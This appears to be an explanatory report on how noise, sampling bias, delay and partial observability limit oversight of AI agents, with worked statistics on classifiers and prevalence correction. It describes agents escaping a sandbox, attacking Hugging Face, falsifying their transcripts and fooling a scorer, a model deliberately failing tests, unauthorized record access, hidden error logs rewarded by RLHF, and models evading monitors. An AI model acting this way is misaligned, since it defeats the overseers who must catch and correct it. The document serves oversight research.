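# Partial observability in monitoring AI systems: noise, sampling bias and delay in oversight signals

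## How overseers learn what an AI system is doing

Companies now give AI systems work that used to need a person, such as answering customers, changing code or drafting legal documents. This work needs human oversight, which the European Union's AI Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper divides oversight into monitoring what the system does and intervening when there is reason to.

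An overseer wants to know the state of an AI system, meaning the facts about it that matter for oversight, whether or not anyone can see them. Examples include how often its agents break a rule this week and whether last night's update made it worse at refusing dangerous requests. No instrument shows these facts directly, so the overseer has to rely on oversight signals, which are any observations that help someone judge the state. Partial observability means that several different states can produce the same signals.

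Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, an idea psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal against a noisy background. The overseer looks for cues (an output far outside the usual range, a broken rule, a disagreement with an outside benchmark) and accumulates evidence until there is enough to act on. The overseer can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Avoiding these errors requires having access to the right cues, noticing them, and reading them correctly. Access suffers when cues are, in their words, "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems", and more training or attention can't make up for cues the overseer never receives.

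### The signals

Most of the other signals are derived from logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record generated by using an AI system, including prompts, replies, calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the tools' output, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Logs matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools. An agent's final result is a poor substitute for the log, because agents have reached good test scores by altering the code that graded them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that only the log shows how an agent achieved its score. Logs protect people only if someone reads them. The AI Act requires automatic logs in Article 12 and effective human oversight in Article 14, and *Agentic process evidence*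 (2026) points out that these are separate duties.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is unusually valuable because it can reveal a plan before it takes effect. However, it does not reliably explain why the model did something. One programmer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, estimated that about 10% of explanations were wrong.

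Since nobody can read all the logs of a busy system, companies use classifiers. A classifier is a second program, often a language model, that reads a log and scores how likely it is to contain some kind of misbehaviour. A score above a chosen threshold produces a flag. AI monitors of this sort are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them on tests in which staff had deliberately provoked the misbehaviour. This figure counts flags, and the number of runs that actually contained misbehaviour, which is part of the underlying state, could be higher or lower.

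In human review, a person reads the log or the finished work and judges it. This seldom happens live. The programmers in the study rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the reasoning. They checked the code afterwards, much as they would check a colleague's.

Complaints come from customers or staff who ran into the problem themselves. They can reveal a fault that no one thought to build a classifier for, but they cover only harm that someone noticed, traced to the AI system and took the trouble to report. An incident report is an account that a company prepares for its managers, a regulator or the public once it has concluded that something went wrong, so it tends to arrive after the other signals.

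### Who sees which signals

Different overseers need different signals. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on a single patient, a designer watches for a slow decline in its performance over many patients, and a compliance officer may use patients' complaints to order retraining. Most of these overseers never see the information the others use.

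The developer, the company that trains the model, sees the most. For agents it runs itself, it can in principle read every log and every line of reasoning, and question the staff involved. But this access does not guarantee that it has checked what its agents did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts how similar incidents, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, then came to light at other developers.

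Banks and hospitals that deploy someone else's model get a different partial view, based on what the agent did on their own systems and what their customers complain about. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Logging every reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and even if the bank were willing to pay, the data would be scattered among firms that do not share it. After an incident, the bank's access to the vendor's technical records may depend on its contract, as Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) tells company lawyers.

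Outside auditors see only what the developer lets them see. Until recently they often saw just the final version of a model, shortly before its release, a practice that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes. Access has since widened. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk staff have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may publish without the company's approval, but evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need it.

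What an auditor sees can differ a good deal from what the public reads. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. After an earlier pilot, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a full report and published only a broad summary. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that they had not verified the company's repairs.

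Regulators mostly rely on incident reports, so what they learn depends on what companies decide to report. Fischer and Presta (2026) set out the reporting deadlines in *AI Goes Off Script*. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the start of 2027. The EU's AI Office expects companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Whether a company must report depends on how an incident is defined, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the American definition. A company that does report may also disclose too little. OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, but the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

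### From an event to a decision

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish, and 100 of those runs break a rule. The prevalence of rule-breaking, meaning the true share of runs in which it occurs, is 0.01%. A classifier checks the logs and flags 90% of the runs that break a rule (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the runs that don't (its false positive rate). The company wants to know how many runs break a rule, but it can count only its total runs and the flags.

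One of the hundred cases begins on a Monday morning, when an agent assigned to speed up a billing program finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to read customer records without permission.

Overseers can learn what an AI system is doing from its logs only if the logs record it, and real logs have gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) collects examples from the large developers. Monitoring at Anthropic missed the calls of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts. In the Hugging Face incident, some of the agents' activity never reached the transcripts because their software containers had reset or stopped early. A complete record can also be false. Some of those agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcript showed different commands from the ones they had run.

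Even if the billing run left an accurate log, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% has a one in ten chance of passing it as harmless, which would end the review. The classifier may also not have been running at all. Strong monitors are expensive, so developers often run cheap ones widely and keep the strong ones for activity that they consider risky. They can misjudge which activity that is. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

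If the classifier flags the run, the run joins a queue. Later filters may discard it before a person sees it, and people may read only part of what is left. False alarms lengthen the queue, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the operators. That report favours monitors that halt an agent, or call a person, during the run. However, much monitoring happens after the run, and the harm may be complete before anyone reviews it. Even quick detection can involve a delay. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. At the invented company, a reviewer reaches the billing run on Wednesday and must work out whether the agent had permission to use that password from a log that may not contain enough information to tell.

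A reviewer who finds a violation reports it to someone who can act on it. Reporting adds further selection and delay, because people choose what to pass on and take time to do so. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then it wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company later conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Such delays seem to be common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes 59 public incidents, compiled by the security firm Manifold Security, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and 24% of cases included a full account of the root cause. This is one vendor's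 count, and it leaves out incidents that never became public.

Finally, managers decide how to respond. They might suspend the agents, remove the password from the file, or do nothing. If they meet the following Monday, the agents will have completed about seven million more runs by then, and the company may have changed the model.

### Noise, bias and delay

Measurement noise is the difference between what a signal indicates about an examined case and what is true of it. A classifier that passes the billing run as harmless produces noise, as does a reviewer who wrongly concludes that the agent had permission.

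Sampling bias occurs when the cases an overseer examines differ systematically from the full set of cases the overseer draws conclusions about. For example, runs that a classifier flagged are not typical of the other runs that day. Missing logs can also cause sampling bias. If containers tend to crash when agents do something strange, the surviving transcripts will underrepresent strange behavior.

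Reporting latency is the time between an event and when someone who can act on it learns of it. In the billing case, this is a week. A late report may still be completely accurate.

More data reduces random error but does not correct sampling bias. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 10% of a chatbot's replies are rude, and that reviewers who make no mistakes estimate this share by reading a random sample. The typical error of their estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of replies they read. This is 3 percentage points with 100 replies and 0.3 points with 10,000. Now suppose the reviewers read only English replies, which make up 80% of the total. If 5% of the English replies and 30% of the others are rude, the overall share is still 10%, but the reviewers' estimate will approach 5% as they read more, and they will become more confident in the wrong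 figure.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that further review can catch a fallible reviewer's slips, but does not help where reviewers do not understand a type of failure well enough to recognise it. A larger sample does not remove a classifier's systematic errors either, although an overseer who knows the error rates can correct the count for them.

Random sampling and accurate reading don't correct for delay. If all 10,000 replies date from last month, a random sample read without mistakes still estimates last month's share of rude replies. If the company replaced the model on the first of this month, that estimate describes the old model.

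## Partial observability: when different states leave the same record

Better sampling and faster reporting help only if the signals depend on what the overseer wants to know. If two states produce the same signals, the overseer cannot tell them apart by collecting more data.

### States, signals and what separates them

The usual mathematical description of this situation is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of states and a probability T(s′ | s) that a system in state s today will be in state s′ tomorrow. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on today's state, not on earlier ones. Each day the state produces an observation o with probability P(o | s), and the overseer sees only the sequence of observations, not the states.

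Suppose a company has updated its AI agents. The update is either sound or faulty, and faulty agents read customer records without permission. Every night a program checks the agents' summaries of their work and sometimes raises an alert. If it raises one on 5% of nights with sound agents and 30% with faulty ones, a month of records is usually enough to tell whether the agents are faulty, since the company should expect 1.5 alerts in the first case and 9 in the second. If the rates are 5% and 6%, the company needs about 5,600 nights, or 15 years, to reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% in either case.

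Suppose that faulty agents never mention the records in their summaries, so the alert rate is 5% in both states. The probability of k alerts in n nights is then C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ in either state, so the number of alerts is no evidence of which state the agents are in. An overseer who initially gave the fault a 10% chance should still give it 10%, however many nights they check. A different signal would help, such as the database's own list of who opened which record.

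Two states that leave the same record today may leave different records later. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, a system is observable if a long enough series of its outputs determines the state it started in. Imagine agents that collect passwords at a constant rate. The state is the number of passwords they hold and the number they add each day. An overseer who sees the total every day can work out both, because totals of 40 and 43 on consecutive days mean 3 are added a day. If the overseer sees only the daily additions, the record is 3, 3, 3 and so on, whether the agents started with no passwords or a thousand.

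Engineers have an exact test for whether a linear system like this one is observable. If the state x changes to Ax at each step and the output is Cx, the system is observable when the matrix that stacks C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, where n is the number of quantities in the state. In the password example n is 2, and the rank is 2 for an overseer who sees totals and 1 for an overseer who sees additions. The test does not account for cost or urgency, so a system can pass it even if a difference shows up only when the agents use the passwords, which may be too late.

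A partially observed Markov decision process adds actions and rewards to the hidden Markov model. The next state depends on the action as well as the present state, and a reward function R(s) scores how good each state is. Some actions are worth taking for the information they produce. For example, an audit of the database doesn't change the agents, but it can distinguish two states that the nightly check can't.

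### Training on what looks good

Partial observability does more damage when the signals feed back into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare two examples of a model's behaviour and pick the better one. A program learns from these choices to predict how people would score any behaviour, and training pushes the model towards high scores. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluators saw everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what follows if they don't.

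In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of states s with a true value G(s), the sum of the rewards along the way. The evaluator sees only a record o and forms a belief B(s | o), a probability distribution over the sequences that could have produced it. The evaluator picks one record over another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first record's expected value under that belief minus the second's, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the record with the higher expected value. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so it learns the apparent value of each sequence and trains the agent to maximise that.

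Evaluators rate some behaviour too highly and some too low. Call the average amounts the overestimation error and the underestimation error. An agent's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. Suppose the agent that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the agent that is truly best. The difference between apparent and true value is then larger for the best-looking agent, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better through more overestimation, and overjustification when an agent reduces underestimation at the expense of true value. They prove that at least one of these must occur.

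One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. With invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure that the log shows is worth −5, a failure that the agent hid is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. An agent that logs openly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and an agent that hides its errors is worth 0. But a hidden failure and no attempt both leave an empty log. An evaluator who thinks 10% of empty logs come from hidden failures values an empty log at −0.6, so the hiding agent appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, and training favours it. Open logging looks better only to an evaluator who thinks more than five in six empty logs come from hidden failures.

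An evaluator's suspicion can also distort training. In another example from the same paper, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the agent can turn on a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that a blank log means success, training can favour the detailed log even though the work is no better. In simulations, the agents switched behaviour exactly at the predicted threshold in the hiding example and, with four exceptions, in this one.

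Designers may not be able to correct for what evaluators can't see, even if they know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. The evaluator's choices depend only on the expected value of each record, so any two value functions that agree on those expected values fit the feedback equally well. For instance, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely and the comparisons put the record's value at 6. Success could be worth 6 in both cases, or 2 without suppression and 10 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values has a reason to suppress messages.

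Just as the sound and faulty updates left the same record, different value functions can produce the same feedback. The feedback determines the value function except for a constant and any function that averages to zero under every belief and could arise as a sum of rewards. Sometimes no nonzero function meets both conditions, as in the example with the silent log. Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in four simulated settings. Ordinary training failed in all four, while training that took account of the evaluator's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. In one of those three, the theory had left the answer open, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

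These proofs assume an idealised evaluator, one person with fixed preferences who weighs every sequence of events that might lie behind a record. Lang and colleagues grant that real people don't do this, but they expect real errors to make matters at least as bad. The theorem about the two failures also assumes that each state always gives the same observation, and that the agent can't directly tell the evaluator something false. It concerns agents that training has fully optimised, and it does not quantify the failures. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge it correctly on average. The theorem establishes the direction in which training pushes agents, but it doesn't predict what any particular model will do.

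### Written reasoning

Adding a signal can separate states that look alike, and for many current models the most informative addition is the chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent cheated. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a monitor that can't read French can't use clear reasoning written in French. Monitorability doesn't require the reasoning to describe faithfully everything that happened inside the model.

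To measure this, the researchers needed cases where they knew the truth. In some experiments they changed the model's instructions, for example by adding a hint, and asked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. In others they set mathematics problems with only a few routes to a correct answer and asked the monitor to identify the one the model had used. They also set impossible coding tasks, where a model's code could pass the tests only if the model had subverted them.

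Their score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. A coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change with prevalence, so it allows fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it can't show what share of a monitor's flags are correct.

Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But some records were still ambiguous. In one test, Guan and colleagues told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. When the model then gave a wrong answer and its reasoning showed no sign of intent, they could not tell whether it had failed on purpose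 or made a mistake. They could infer only that some of these answers were deliberate, based on the overall results.

This signal has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. It sometimes escaped the monitors when testers instructed it to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text.

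The decline also appears when nobody asks the model to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the tests Guan and colleagues designed, Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when both models wrote at length, but it remained in a test on health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw only actions did better, partly because Astra was less skilled at concealing a violation in one of the tests.

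These results make another of OpenAI's findings harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Ignoring false alarms, the number of flags is the number of violations multiplied by the monitor's sensitivity. Astra could therefore have committed half as many violations as Sol, or the same number with the monitor half as likely to catch each one. OpenAI's separate alignment tests suggest that Astra does misbehave less, but some of the difference in flags may still come from weaker detection, and the flag counts alone can't show how much.

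A chain of thought shows only what a model needs, or happens, to write down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning and estimates that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to exhausting the test set, but even its low end exceeds the 7 minutes that the same project had earlier predicted models might pass by 2028. OpenAI is somewhat reassured by evidence that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. That evidence becomes less reassuring as models complete longer tasks without writing anything.

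### Corrected output

Reviewers and automatic checks often repair an agent's mistakes before anyone counts them. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking, because the corrected output hides the agent's own competence. If the agent gets a share r of its tasks right and the reviewer fixes a share c of its failures, the share of finished work that is right is r + (1 − r)c. In Azevedo's worked example, r is 0.667 and c is 0.70, so 90% of the finished work is right and the agent looks 1.35 times as accurate as it is.

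Other states produce the same 90%. The agent could be right 80% of the time with a reviewer who catches half its failures, or right 50% of the time with a reviewer who catches 80% of them. Managers who see only finished work can't tell these cases apart. If they remove the reviewer because of the 90% figure, quality will fall to 80%, 67% or 50%, depending on which agent they had.

Masking also hides declines in the agent's performance. With c at 0.70, each percentage point drop in the agent's success rate lowers the success rate of the finished work by only 0.3 points, and a reviewer who becomes more alert as errors increase can keep the finished rate from falling at all. Azevedo therefore argues that companies should keep and score the agent's original work, and base its authority on its success rate before correction. This argument is supported by mathematics and simulation, so the 1.35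 figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for a real company. The formula also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct work.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had an unusually rich record. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant its test agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to leave messages for one another. The investigators received more than 70,000 of these messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

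The investigators could work out the order of the main events by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. An automated search of the transcripts indicated that about 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how an automatic scorer graded their tests, so that they could fool it. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the exact action in which an agent had written each one. They found it for 93.

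OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These held only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR could not judge from them how sophisticated the coordination was, and it had not yet discovered that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

Even the fuller data was incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and some communication took place elsewhere. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments. METR acknowledges that more thorough falsification could have gone undetected, but considers this unlikely because it would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate skill.

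No team could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR didn't catch any of them lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

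Coordination of this kind is hard to see in any one agent's log. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to learn something useful to the others, and several of these runs crashed. Such a crash looks like an ordinary failure to an overseer who cannot see the messages or the reasoning. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. A single recipient's log may contain little more than a request and a small task.

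There is also a statistical reason. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents contacts an outside server in 1% of hours (the figures are invented). If the agents act independently, about ten of them contact it in a typical hour. If they act together, all 1,000 contact it in one hour out of 100, and none in the other 99. Each agent's log has the same statistics in both cases, so an overseer can see the difference only by lining up the logs by time. METR's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

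### "Nothing bad in the record, so nothing bad happened"

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to state that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A clean record is still often some evidence of good behaviour. The strength of that evidence depends on whether misbehaviour would have left a trace, whether the trace would have survived unaltered, whether a person or program would have examined it, and whether the examiner would have recognised what it showed.

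Whether misbehaviour leaves a trace depends on what the logs cover. An agent that opens a customer's file leaves a trace in the database's access log, if there is one, but may not mention it in its own summary. Intentions are less likely than actions to leave a trace, especially when a model writes out little of its reasoning.

Traces can also disappear or change. In the Hugging Face incident, container resets erased some traces and agents falsified their transcripts. Comparing separate records is a good way to detect such changes. METR took messages from the message board and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, which would expose a loss or alteration that affected only one of the two.

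The premise about examination fails completely if the monitor isn't running, as happened with OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors during those tests. It can fail partly even in a careful investigation. METR ran twelve automated searches over its full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

Falsified entries can also go unrecognized. The search that found the 96 transcripts with falsified entries missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that set up the main message board.

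Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose misbehaviour leaves a trace 95% of the time, the trace survives 95% of the time, someone examines a surviving trace 50% of the time, and the examiner recognises it 90% of the time. The record then reveals misbehaviour about 41% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9) and looks clean the other 59%. If harmless behaviour always leaves a clean record, an overseer who initially gave misbehaviour a 10% chance should lower this to about 6% on finding nothing. Examining every surviving trace would raise the chance of detection to 81% and lower the overseer's estimate after a clean record to about 2%. If any of the four probabilities is zero, the record looks clean whatever the agents did, and the estimate stays at 10%.

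## Measurement noise: false alarms, misses and corrected rates

How well an overseer can correct a count of flags for the monitor's mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

### Random error, constant error and drift

A language model may give different answers when it reads the same text twice, and this is a random error. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had a small language model search 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of four problems, including mental ill health and homelessness. They split the longer logs into pieces and ran the model five times on each piece. When it found no evidence, it nearly always found none in all five runs. When its most common answer was "strong evidence", all five runs agreed for only about half to two-thirds of the pieces. Taking the most common answer from several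 runs reduces this kind of error.

Having a model repeat a task does not remove a constant error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI essay grading, found that two models could agree equally well with human graders about which essays were better, yet differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays because one was much stricter. Averaging repeated grades made them more stable but no more accurate.

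An overseer who only compares one month with the next can often tolerate a constant error, since it affects both months. But sometimes the judge itself changes, which is known as drift. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. A new grading prompt can also cause drift. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives the example of a judge newly instructed to pick the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. On a chart of average scores, this would look as if the system had got worse.

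Moving the threshold can't always correct a monitor's errors. In a test from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a new version of the model Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals it graded the same score, so no threshold could separate those proposals.

Overseers can tell drift in the judge from a change in the system by keeping a fixed set of old outputs and regrading them periodically. The outputs haven't changed, so a consistent change in their scores must come from the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading a set of only 20 essays detected four out of five shifts.

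### Rare violations and false alarms

At the invented company from the first section, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 runs that break a rule each day. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct. The flagged rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true prevalence of 0.01%.

The classifier still classifies 99.9% of all runs correctly. Its false alarms outnumber its correct flags because there are so many harmless runs. If 1% of runs broke a rule, the same classifier would raise 9,000 correct flags and 990 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. On a test set in which half the runs break a rule, 99.9% of its flags would be right. That last figure is accurate for the test set, but a developer who quoted it would badly mislead a manager who has to staff the review queue.

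For the same reason, reducing false alarms changes the number of flags much more than catching more violations. Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add 10 flags a day, while halving its false positive rate would remove 500.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how labelling errors affect a system that Pinterest runs every day. The system estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. It draws a sample with known probabilities and has a language model label it. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will report about 0.19%. Relative to the true share, missed violations can lower the estimate by at most the fraction the labeller misses, here 10%, while the error from false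 positives grows without limit as violations get rarer.

Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. It also treats a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect, because at low prevalence labelling errors mostly push the figure upwards. When an alert fires, the team relabels the same items and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to policy experts. Dobi and colleagues say that the false positives are usually borderline content, so an inflated estimate still reflects unpleasant content that users saw. They also find that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in what people post cause more of the day-to-day variation in the figures than sampling error does, and labelling more items does little about those two causes.

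### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An overseer who knows the classifier's error rates can estimate the prevalence from the flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), for use in medicine. Machine learning researchers call it the adjusted count.

Let π be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The flagged rate p is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

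p = πs + (1 − π)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = π(s − f), and therefore

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

For the invented company this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which is the true prevalence of 0.01%. If s equals f, the classifier flags violations and harmless runs at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and the flagged rate doesn't depend on the prevalence, so the flags can't help estimate it.

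The correction is unreliable when violations are rare, because it takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the false positive rate is really 0.10%. If the company assumes 0.11%, it estimates about −11 violations a day, and if it assumes 0.09%, it estimates 211. An error in the assumed sensitivity matters far less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives an estimate of 113.

A negative estimate is at least a warning, since it is inconsistent with the assumed error rates, according to the notes to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*. But chance can also produce one. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would typically move a day's estimate by about 35 violations, so a company with no violations would get a negative estimate on about half of all days. Averaging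 over a month reduces this variation to about 6 violations, but it doesn't correct a wrong false positive rate, which shifts every day's estimate in the same direction.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Companies usually have to estimate the error rates themselves, by having people label a validation set and comparing their labels with the classifier's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. If the company classifies n runs and its validation set contains m₀ harmless runs and m₁ violations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

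[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the flagged rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. When π is tiny, the sensitivity term is almost zero and most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Suppose people at the invented company check 100,000 harmless runs and 100 violations. The estimate for one day is then 100 violations, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 330. Most companies could not afford to check that many runs by hand, and if they did, they would still not know whether they had a problem.

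Reviewing the flagged runs takes much less work. If people check all 1,090 and find 90 real violations, they can divide 90 by the classifier's 90% sensitivity to estimate 100 violations in total, without knowing the false positive rate. The company still has to get the sensitivity from other data, because the flagged runs don't include the violations the classifier missed.

The correction works better when the outcome is common, as in tests that ask what share of a model's answers are correct. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge graded 1,000 answers, and they used 200 labelled answers for validation. Ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore the judge's errors, almost never contained the true score. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. The corrected intervals also achieved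 this coverage on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

With intervals that wide, a company might do better to drop the judge and use its human labels directly. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for when this is so. It implies that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time to help, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though a small model was on an easier benchmark.

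Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) ran into the same problem in *AuAu*, a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models. They used the adjusted count to correct the rate at which AI judges found that a model's written answers agreed with authoritarian statements. For EuroLLM 9B, they report a corrected rate of 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. Publishing only the 52% would hide how imprecise the estimate is.

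### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error directly. It averages the machine's labels over many cases, then adds the average difference between the human and machine labels (human minus machine) on a small random sample that people have checked. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of papers that apply this method to AI evaluation.

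Suppose a classifier flags 13.5% of a chatbot's 100,000 replies as rude. People read a random sample of 500 replies and find that 10.8% are rude, while the classifier flagged 14.4% of the same 500. The classifier therefore overstates the rate in the sample by 14.4 − 10.8 = 3.6 points, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 13.5 − 3.6 = 9.9%. This is lower than the 10.8% that the readers found because the sample contained a larger share of flagged replies than the full set.

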